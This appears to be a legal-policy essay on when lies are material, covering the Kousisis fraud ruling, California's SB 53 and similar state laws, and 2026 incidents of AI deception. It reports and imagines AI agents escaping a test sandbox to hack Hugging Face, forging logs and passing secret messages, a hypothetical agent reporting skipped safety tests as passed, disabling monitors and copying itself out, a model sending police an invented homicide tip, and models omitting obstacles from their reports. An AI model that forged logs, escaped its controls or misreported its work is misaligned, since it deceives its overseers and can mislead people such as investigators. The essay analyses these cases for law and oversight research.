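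An AI agent could mislead its reviewer in the same way. Suppose it runs every safety test, reports the results accurately, and falsely adds that a competitor is about to release a similar model. The lie might well persuade the reviewer to approve the release sooner, so it would pass the natural-tendency test, but it would not go to the essence of a safety review. A company that adopted the strictest of these tests would therefore excuse some manipulation that works.

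### Was the supplier essential?

Justice Thomas, who wrote *Escobar*, joined Barrett's opinion but doubted that the lie about Markias was material. He used the government's test as a baseline, without deciding whether it governs wire fraud. In his view, the contracts were for "bridge repairs, not minority hiring". They were more than a thousand pages long and imposed many other conditions, including a general ban on materials made by convicts. PennDOT had to deduct money for late or unsatisfactory work, but breaking the disadvantaged-business rule only "may" have led to termination.

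Thomas also cited reports that contractors commonly used minority-owned and women-owned firms as fronts. The rule might not have mattered much to officials if they had to assume that many contractors were cheating and hired them anyway. He also questioned whether the program was constitutional, because it presumed that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged. He thought a reasonable person would not attach importance to an unconstitutional condition.

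Sotomayor thought the lie was material even under the government's test. Of the 17 warranties in the contract documents, only the disadvantaged-business warranty expressly called a failure to comply a material breach that could end the contract. PennDOT had devoted a phase of the bidding to checking that contractors had found a qualified partner. The federal grants also depended on compliance, so without the requirement PennDOT could not have gone ahead with the projects as funded. She added that the defendants would not have needed an elaborate scheme if PennDOT had been indifferent to the requirement.

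Sotomayor's point about funding is the strongest on either side, because it explains why PennDOT could not have overlooked the truth. The deductions for late work show that PennDOT cared about the painting, but they don't show that it was indifferent to the supplier. Thomas conceded that nobody claimed officials knew about this fraud, and *Escobar* gives weight to payment only when the government has actual knowledge of the violation. There is also evidence that the federal government took such frauds seriously. *The Cost of a Lie* (Tillipman, 2025) cites testimony that the federal transportation department's inspector general had investigated 72 allegations of disadvantaged-business fraud in five years, leading to a total of nearly 14 years of prison time.

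The constitutional argument could matter more in later cases. Kousisis and Alpha never challenged the program, but Thomas noted that a federal court in Kentucky had already issued a preliminary order against the government's use of these goals.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each justice described the bargain. The supplier was a side issue if PennDOT was buying painted bridges, but essential if it was buying painted bridges that federal grants would pay for. The essence test therefore has the same weakness that Barrett found in the defendants' own proposal. They accepted that a seller who delivers something "different" from what was promised commits fraud even if it is worth as much, and she replied that anything can count as different if it is described specifically enough.

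### Gorsuch's babysitter

Gorsuch agreed that prosecutors need not prove financial loss, but he would require them to prove an injury, meaning that the scheme would have left the victim without what the defendant promised. He imagined a babysitter who tells a couple over the phone that she has no criminal record, although she has an old burglary conviction. She looks after the children very well, and the couple pay her. Gorsuch thought she obviously should not face federal fraud charges.

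The materiality requirement does not protect the babysitter, because reasonable parents would care about her burglary conviction. Gorsuch's injury rule is meant to protect her, since the couple got the childcare they paid for. Kousisis would still lose under that rule, because PennDOT paid for work done with a disadvantaged supplier and did not get it.

Gorsuch objected to a footnote in which Barrett wrote that a victim who parts with property because of a material lie has suffered enough of an injury. He called it "unsound dicta" (dicta are remarks that do not bind later courts), while Barrett called it "essential to our holding".

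Gorsuch's concern about punishing harmless lies is reasonable, but his rule may not protect the babysitter from conviction, because parents who ask about a criminal record could say that they were hiring a sitter without one. He admitted that it is not always easy to tell whether someone delivered what they promised, but said that deciding materiality is no easier. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, made the opposite choice from Barrett, proposing to drop materiality and keep the injury rule.

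Gorsuch's rule clearly covers the AI agent that reported three skipped safety tests as passed, because a company that asked for those tests did not get them, even if the model turns out to be safe. The rule would not cover an agent that ran every test and lied only about a competitor's plans, since the company would have received what it asked for.

### Lower courts since May 2025

Commentators disagreed about which standard prosecutors would argue for next. Cooke, in *Federal fraud after Kousisis*, thought the government was unlikely to abandon the essence test after endorsing it before the Supreme Court. *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, predicted that line prosecutors would push for a less demanding standard. It cited two early trial-court rulings, *Peraire-Bueno* and *Madigan*, that applied *Kousisis* but defined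 materiality by the natural-tendency test.

*Madigan* concerned Michael Madigan, the former speaker of the Illinois House. The Seventh Circuit upheld his convictions in April 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Madigan Corruption Convictions Upheld by Seventh Circuit* (2026) describes arguments about his intent and the meaning of "corruptly", not materiality.

Some appeals courts had already limited fraud to lies about the "nature of the bargain", a rule close to both the government's test and Gorsuch's. In *United States v. James Milheiser*, a 2024 case about printer toner, the Ninth Circuit faulted the government's theory because it let jurors convict sellers whose customers had received the toner they ordered at the agreed price. Yet the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.35 Wire Fraud*, defines a material statement as one with a natural tendency to influence a person to part with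 money or property. These rules can coexist if the first sets what the lie must be about and the second sets how much influence it must be able to have.

In *United States v. Russ* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit still used the nature-of-the-bargain rule, though it recognized that *Kousisis* had partly overruled the decision the rule came from. The defendants had helped sell fake nursing diplomas, which the buyers used to get licenses and jobs. Employers testified that they would not have hired or promoted the buyers had they known the truth. The court compared the "counterfeit nurses" to a fake diamond and wrote that it would not matter if their work had been adequate. The lie would be material under any of the tests, so the case does little to show which one is right.

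Other courts have relied on *Kousisis* mainly for its holding about loss. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wanted to tell jurors that he had intended to return customers' money and could have done so if his investments had been given more time. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Second Circuit cited *Kousisis* in ruling that the trial judge could exclude those arguments. Molly White notes in her newsletter that some of the investments, particularly a stake in the AI company Anthropic, did make money and helped repay customers. The court upheld his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order in June 2026, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*.

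The most direct dispute about how to prove materiality is in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jesenik* (2025), which upheld the wire fraud convictions of three executives of Aequitas, an investment company. The court rejected their argument that disclaimers in their contracts made their sales pitches immaterial, especially to "accredited" investors. According to Devin's Digest (2025), which quotes the opinion, a statement's materiality depends on its audience, but the statute protects "the naive as well as the worldly-wise". The court also approved the trial judge's decision to let jurors hear that investors had relied on the pitches, according to a summary published under a co-defendant's name, *United States v. Rice*.

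One of the executives then asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Tremonte (2026) challenges what he describes as a Ninth Circuit rule that bars defendants from using individual investors' behavior to disprove materiality. Such a rule would stop a swindler from escaping conviction by choosing careless victims. But it fits poorly with Barrett's statement that materiality depends on the recipient's likely or actual behavior, and with *Escobar*, under which defendants can cite what the government did when it knew the truth. If the petition describes the rule correctly, it is also one-sided, because prosecutors can show that investors relied on a statement while the defence cannot show that others ignored it.

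## California's SB 53 (2025): statements by AI developers and deception by their models

The Supreme Court left open in *Kousisis* what makes a lie material. Four months later California enacted SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but does not define "materially". It also requires developers to report some cases in which their own models deceive them. This duty depends on what the deception reveals about the model, not on whether it could have changed anyone's decision.

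The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before count as large developers, and they must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

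SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

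### The ban on false statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the act requires, so it also covers interviews and blog posts.

The act exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances", so the exemption does not protect an honest but careless claim. This makes the required fault close to negligence, as in the EU's rules on false information. The act does not specify who has to prove good faith.

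A large developer that breaks the ban can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to the full text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), half of the ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

Legislators softened the ban before passing it. The version described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had no good-faith exception. By September, according to a later analysis by the same committee, the bill's drafters had added one and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

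### What "materially" could mean

The act defines twelve terms, but not "materially". A court seems more likely to borrow the meaning from the law of fraud and false statements, where the word describes a falsehood's bearing on a decision, than to read "materially false" as "false by a wide margin". The second reading is possible because the act elsewhere uses related words to mean roughly "substantial". For example, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version. *Kungys* and *Escobar* interpret federal statutes, so they would guide but not bind a California court interpreting this state law.

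That meaning requires a decision that the falsehood could affect, and SB 53 provides no obvious one because no state official approves a model before its release. In *Tao*, the Tenth Circuit ordered an acquittal because the grant agencies had nothing left to decide, and a developer could make the same argument about a false claim on its website. California could reply that the Attorney General must decide whether to investigate and customers must decide whether to use the model. The legislature's findings support counting both kinds of decision, since they mention the need to give "the government and the public" accurate information.

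Suppose a large developer releases a new model and announces that outside evaluators completed all twelve planned tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluators completed only nine before running out of time, and the staff who wrote the announcement knew this.

Under the *Kungys* reading, the statement is material if it was capable of influencing a decision. An official who believed the announcement would have less reason to question the company than one who knew that three tests were missing. That difference would probably make the statement material, even if the chance of an inquiry was modest and the model later passed the tests.

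Under the *Escobar* reading, a court would look for evidence of how officials respond to such gaps. If other developers had publicly disclosed unfinished outside tests, and the Attorney General had known and done nothing, the company could argue that the gap was minor. The act's requirement to describe the role of outside evaluators would count against the company but not decide the case. The company would probably lose if the three tests were the only ones that covered an essential step in making a weapon.

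The two readings may often lead to the same result for now. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is little record of how officials react, and a court would have to rely mostly on what a reasonable person would consider important. The *Kungys* reading seems to suit the ban better. The demanding standard in *Escobar* was partly a response to the thousands of rules that a contractor might break, whereas SB 53's ban covers one subject, which the legislature considered important enough to regulate.

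The Attorney General may be able to avoid the question of materiality. The same penalty clause covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" or fails to publish a required document, and neither violation depends on materiality. If the company's framework had promised twelve outside tests, leaving out three would break the law whatever the announcement said. The meaning of "materially" matters most when a company makes a false claim about something its framework never promised.

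### When a model deceives its developer

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Three require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Each of these conditions could exclude a case like that of the AI agent that reported three skipped safety tests as passed.

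*A frontier model.* If the company built its agent on a smaller model, the act only encourages a report.

The act refers to a model that "uses deceptive techniques" but does not define deception or mention knowledge. The word "techniques" fits a forged log better than a single false line in a report, although a court could apply it to either.

The phrase "against the frontier developer" means that the agent has to deceive the company that developed it. If the company had rented the agent from another laboratory, a lie to the company's reviewer would not count. A lie aimed only at a regulator or an outside evaluator would not count either.

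The phrase "to subvert the controls or monitoring" could describe either the purpose of the deception or its result. A failed attempt counts under the first reading, while the second requires that the monitoring actually broke down. Neither reading requires a decision to change, because a monitor can miss something that nobody would have acted on.

The duty to report a model's deception applies only outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Researchers sometimes set up situations that encourage a model to deceive them. If developers had to report every resulting deception to the state, they would have a reason to run fewer tests.

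The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which means it has to be evidence of a greater danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. This is the hardest condition to meet, and it was not in the July draft. The act does not specify the baseline for this increase, which could be the developer's last published assessment or the risk from an otherwise similar model that did not deceive anyone.

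Because of the last condition, the incidents that developers must report can differ sharply from the lies that would be material. Suppose the three skipped tests duplicated others and had nothing to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control, and the agent's false report persuades the reviewer to release the model a week early. The lie would be material even under an actual-effect test because it changed an oversight decision, but the company probably would not have to report it because it reveals little about catastrophic risk. Now suppose the agent switches off a monitor, copies itself to an outside server and forges the log to hide this, but an engineer notices within a minute and restores everything. The forged log may be strong evidence that the model can evade control, even though it changed no decision.

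The false-testimony clause in *Kungys* similarly treats a lie as evidence about the person who told it. SB 53 is narrower because the deception must reveal a particular kind of danger.

Under the act, the developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer can be fined for failing to report, but the act does not punish the deception itself. Because nobody has to blame the model for anything, the act can mostly be applied without deciding what the model knew, though the word "deceptive" still raises that question.

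A single falsehood could fall under both parts of the act. If the company believed the agent's report and repeated its claims to the public, the good-faith exception might protect it, but only if it was reasonable to trust the agent without checking the logs. Once the company learned the truth, it could no longer repeat the claims in good faith, and it would have to consider whether the agent's deception was reportable.

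### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a closed testing environment, apparently to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared what was known in July with SB 53's definition. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, though no public evidence showed that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the breach had injured nobody and done limited financial harm.

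At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

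The forged logs supply the main evidence of deception that Arnold and Llerena had found missing. The case for increased risk is also stronger than the small amount of damage suggests, because the agents carried out unsupervised cyberattacks and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe in the act's definition. OpenAI could still answer that an attack on one company's servers falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The question is at least close, and OpenAI, as the developer, had to answer it first.

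Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes reporting depend on facts that incident reports are meant to help officials find out. A company often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk, or even whether it involved deception, until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would make deception alone enough to require a report, and would also cover other unexpected behaviour and security failures.

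Requiring a report of every deception could overwhelm officials with minor cases, since AI agents make many small false claims about their work. Arnold and Llerena respond that a broad requirement is manageable when each report takes little effort. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. They also suggest that companies could combine less urgent incidents in periodic reports. That would preserve more information than the present rule, which lets a company tell the state nothing if it decides the risk has not materially increased.

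### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted both of SB 53's provisions on falsehood in almost the same words, including the good-faith exception. New York did so by replacing the original text of its RAISE Act. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

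The original act banned "knowingly" making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under it, the National Law Review reports. "Materially" seems to have applied only to misleading statements, so the act would have banned any knowing falsehood in those documents. The amended ban, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a false statement to be material but no longer requires knowledge. It also covers statements outside those documents.

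The amendment also changed which incidents must be reported. The original text on the New York State Senate website required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Its categories included critical failures of technical controls, which need not involve deception or injury. Agents that escape a closed testing environment have defeated a technical control, so the original act might have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

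New York's law omits the materiality requirement for one filing. Large developers must file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts, and the state's oversight office can act, after notice and a hearing, against a company that "submits false information" in it. Read literally, this makes it easier to act against a company for a trivial error about an office address than for a false claim about catastrophic risk.

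Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies claim. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section that includes the ban on false statements, and is entitled to see unredacted documents. An auditor who compared the hypothetical announcement about twelve tests with the evaluators' records would find the three missing tests.

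| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
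| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The reporting deadlines differ in when they begin as well as in length. A California developer that suspects its model of deceiving it can argue that it has not yet "discovered" an incident, while in New York and Illinois a well-founded suspicion is enough for the period to begin.

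### The red line from Beijing

In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. The red line on deception concerns systems that can consistently cause their designers or regulators to misunderstand them. It differs from SB 53's definition in its requirements for capability, repetition and effect.

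The red line concerns what a system is able to do, so a system could cross it without ever having deceived anyone outside a test. However, the system must be able to mislead people consistently, which one successful lie would not prove. SB 53 requires an actual episode, but one can be enough. It may also cover an attempt that fooled nobody, whereas the red line requires that someone end up with a false belief. Neither rule requires the deception to change anyone's decision.

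Suppose researchers run 100 tests designed to tempt a model to hide its abilities, and it fools its designers in 95 of them. That would be good evidence that the model has crossed the Beijing line, but SB 53's definition excludes those tests. If the model forged one log during ordinary work and an engineer caught it, the developer might have to report the forgery under SB 53, though it would be little evidence of what the model can do consistently.

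The Beijing line protects regulators as well as designers, which SB 53's definition does not. But an official applying it would need to know how often a system must succeed in misleading a reviewer, how careful that reviewer must be, and what kind of test to use. SB 53 also has vague terms, but an investigator can apply them to an event that took place.

### Accusations, silence and proposals for a stronger law

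The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice in 2026. In February, it said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, including protections against deception and sabotage of safety research (Fortune, 2026). In September, it said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Attorney General could pursue either accusation as a failure to follow the framework or to publish a required document, without proving that OpenAI had made a materially false statement.

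Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. How well developers are otherwise complying is hard to tell, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymized summaries until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

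Some critics worry that the ban on false statements will make companies say less. A company can avoid making false statements about catastrophic risk by never discussing it, and its lawyers may recommend doing so. The risk of silence is greatest for unpopular warnings, which a hostile official could call misleading.

Defenders of the ban reply that SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, so they cannot stay completely silent, and that penalizing bad-faith falsehoods makes those documents more reliable. They add that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. This reply works well for the required documents but is weaker for interviews and blog posts, since companies can stop doing them. The good-faith exception should protect a researcher who gives an honest and reasoned estimate of the danger, but a cautious company may not want to argue in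 court about what was reasonable. The effect also depends on how courts read "materially". Under the natural-tendency test, a careless remark in an interview could count if it might have influenced an official, while a standard like *Escobar*'s would excuse minor slips.

The breaches have increased support for a stronger law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and that none of the incidents triggered SB 53. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called in August for the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) wrote that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about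 serious incidents.

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom's office released recommendations that go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If legislators adopt these proposals, officials will have to decide whether a model meets the standards and whether to shut it down. A court asking whether a developer's false statement was material would then have a specific official decision to consider.

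## False and incomplete statements by AI models in 2026, and how researchers count them

California requires AI developers to report a model's deception only if it reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. In late 2026, companies disclosed two more ordinary cases. An Anthropic model invented a witness's account of a murder and sent it to the police. OpenAI found that its newest models more often failed to mention that something had blocked their work. Whether either case counts as deception depends on the definition. Researchers disagree, much as courts do, about whether a falsehood has to fool anyone.

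### The Philadelphia tip

Late on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of those pages was about an unsolved killing and included the tip form.

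Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report at length, gives the model's wording. The model wrote that it might know something about the case and claimed to remember a person "matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty.

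Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

The statement was therefore an invented memory, made to the police department. *Gaudin*'s question is what the agency was trying to decide, and here the police had to decide whether to follow up on the tip. An anonymous message with no details is a weak lead, but a detective who believed it might have asked residents about that street again or looked for camera footage. The form was also meant to collect this kind of statement.

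The tip had no reported effect on the investigation. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that the notification email went to spam, which suggests that a filter stopped the tip. If so, the tip was blocked by a filter that presumably had no information about the murder, and its failure is weak evidence of what a detective would have done after reading it. How Philadelphia detectives usually treat vague anonymous tips would be better evidence, but the published accounts do not cover that.

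On September 28, Anthropic found the submission in its test logs, 72 days after the model sent it. The company notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on October 8, according to a note in Anthropic's report. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

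If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misdirected the investigation for more than eleven weeks before anyone could correct it. Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time, so faster monitoring would have helped more than faster notification.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it has identified "had minimal real-world impact". It thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change.

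That explanation is plausible. Getting a detective to believe the tip would have served no obvious goal of the model's, and the empty contact fields look more like a sample entry than a serious attempt to deceive. But the explanation concerns the model's state of mind, and an innocent tip can still be material because the police would have read the same words whatever produced them. Minimal impact is separate from both intent and materiality. It describes what happened after the model submitted the form, and even a deliberate falsehood can turn out to be harmless.

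The police could confirm that the tip existed and when it arrived, but Anthropic is the main source for what the model had been told to do and how often it did something similar. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

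### Obstacles that go unmentioned

In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Such a report can be a half-truth. Suppose a manager asks an agent to check a year of invoices against the company's bank statements, but the March statement is missing. The agent could respond in several ways:

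- It writes that every invoice for the year matches. This is false.
- It writes that the invoices it checked match the statements. This is true, but a manager who does not know about the missing file will probably assume that the agent checked all of them.
- It returns a table in which the March row is blank. This does not explain the problem, but it shows the manager where to look.

None of the three reports mentions the missing file, but only the first two are likely to mislead. A test that counted only that omission would treat all three alike. The rate of omissions is therefore a useful measure of how often a model leaves out a relevant kind of fact, but not of how often it makes materially false statements.

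Judging whether an omission is material also requires knowing what the report was for. The missing March statement matters if the manager is about to certify the accounts, but a missing logo for the cover page probably doesn't. In either case the addressee is the person who assigned the work, who has to decide whether to accept it, supply what was missing or look more closely. An omission can keep the manager from considering the last two options, because there is no reason to look for a file that nobody has said is missing.

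The same applies to the AI agent that skipped three safety tests. If it had skipped them because a file was missing, a reviewer who knew this might have needed only a few minutes to replace it.

OpenAI's finding is about what the models wrote. It does not show that an omission led a manager to accept unfinished work or an overseer to approve something they would otherwise have refused. "More often" compares the new models with an earlier one, so it does not show whether the omissions are common.

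OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. So the models can often report an obstacle when asked, which makes it less likely that they simply failed to detect it. The reason for the omissions remains unclear, because a model that had learned to write short, confident summaries might respond to the instructions in the same way as one that had learned to hide its failures. Asking also spares a company from having to argue about what an agent's silence implied. If a reviewer's form requires the agent to list everything it could not complete, an agent that failed to complete something but leaves the list empty has made a false statement.

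### Does deception need a victim?

Researchers have not settled on a definition of AI deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite their own review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023) gives an influential definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Under this definition, a failed attempt to deceive does not count as deception. Ward and colleagues tried to make the definition testable for AI systems by inferring beliefs and intentions from behaviour. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if bringing it about is part of the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen differently if the outcome were already guaranteed.

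Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, drop the requirement of intent and keep the requirement of an effect. They borrow from research on animal signals, in which biologists can call a signal deceptive without deciding what the animal meant by it. Their definition describes a signaler that sends a signal to a receiver. The receiver forms a belief and then acts on it. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

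1. The receiver's action brings the signaler an actual or potential benefit.
2. The action is a reasonable response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief differs from the signaler's own belief.

The Philadelphia tip doesn't meet this definition because no police officer read it, so it produced neither a belief nor an action. It probably wouldn't meet it even if a detective had followed it up, since it is hard to see how that would have benefited the model. The word "potential" applies only to the benefit, so the survey's definition still requires a receiver who acts.

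The third condition requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaler's, but not to be false. Suppose an agent's log wrongly records that a safety test failed, and the agent reports that the test passed. If the reviewer releases the model because of the report, the agent has deceived the reviewer under this definition, even though the test had passed. A law against false statements would normally not cover the report, because it was true.

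Defining deception by its effect suits people who want to know what harm it does. It also distinguishes deception from a model's ordinary mistakes, which *AI Deception* treats as a separate problem that calls for better training data and more capable models. But as with the actual-effect test, the count depends on how careful the audience is, so a researcher comparing two models needs a measure that doesn't vary with the audience.

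### What ASSERT counts as material

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name, developed at Microsoft, for auditing AI systems. A researcher writes down what behaviour to look for, and the software helps generate test conversations, runs them and scores the results. In the main case study, the researchers looked for "material conversational misrepresentation" by chatbots. They did not require proof of intent, because a transcript alone cannot show what a model intended. They also did not require anyone to have believed the chatbot.

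A statement is a misrepresentation if it conflicts with a fixed set of documents, facts and records that the audit treats as true, or if it claims more certainty or verification than those materials support. The researchers count implications and selective omissions as well as direct assertions. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the skipped safety tests, a model says "I ran the code and the tests passed" when the transcript shows that it ran no code.

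The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would "plausibly and non-trivially change" what a user understands about the task, relies on or decides. "Plausibly" is close to the natural-tendency test, since a change need not be certain or even likely. "Non-trivially" excludes minor matters, as *Escobar* does. The definition is broader than either legal test in one respect, because a change in the user's understanding is enough even if the user's decision would have been the same.

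The definition also depends on the "declared use", the setting that the researcher specifies in advance. Here it was a general chatbot whose answers could affect a user's decisions. A company auditing agents that report to safety reviewers could declare that setting instead, and a claim about skipped tests might then be material even if it would not have been in casual conversation. In effect, the researcher has to answer *Gaudin*'s question of what decision the listener is trying to make, and has to do so before the audit begins.

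Several other choices resemble legal rules. A later correction does not erase an earlier misrepresentation, much as the Fourth Circuit judges a false statement by its potential effect when it is made. A specific and timely warning about uncertainty can prevent a statement from counting, as can a clear signal that the text is fiction, role-play or a hypothetical example. If an auditor applied the same definition to Claude Haiku 4.5's Philadelphia tip, the exclusion for fiction and examples would not apply. The model may have been writing example content, but the police could not tell that from the form.

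AI models, not people, apply the definition. One model plays a user and talks to the chatbot for up to six turns. A second model, the judge, checks the transcript against ten criteria. Six describe misconduct, such as inventing evidence, misleading by omission, or giving in to pressure from the user, and four describe good conduct, such as admitting uncertainty. For each criterion, the judge decides whether the conversation gave the chatbot a chance to meet or violate it, then marks the chatbot as compliant or not and gives a short reason. A single failure makes the transcript non-compliant.

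Under that scoring rule, a chatbot fails if it invents a source or if it does not express uncertainty when the conversation calls for it. The share of failed transcripts is therefore not the same as the share that contain a material falsehood.

The rule also magnifies small errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability *α*, and *k* criteria apply to a transcript, the chance that the judge fails a faultless transcript is 1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*, assuming the errors are independent. With ten criteria and an error rate of 2%, about 18% of faultless transcripts would fail. Fogliato and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, not an estimate of their judges' errors, and all ten criteria will rarely apply at once. Still, adding criteria can make the same chatbot look more deceptive.

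### How much the count depends on the judge

The researchers ran 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, five for each combination of six kinds of misconduct and four kinds of situation. GPT-5.5 also judged the transcripts and rated 82% of them compliant. When it scored the same transcripts five times, the figure stayed between 81% and 83%. When the researchers generated new conversations from the same scenarios, the figure ranged from 82% to 87%.

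Changing the simulated user had a larger effect. Grok 4.3 played the user in the first set of conversations, and the compliance rate rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user instead. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5, which was also the model being tested, behaved better or the simulated user gave it fewer opportunities to fail.

The pass rate also depended on how strong the evidence of misconduct had to be. About 80% of the transcripts passed when the judge had to flag any plausible sign of misconduct, and more than 90% passed when it had to flag only direct and unambiguous evidence. A legal system similarly decides how strong the proof of a lie must be, separately from how important the lie must be.

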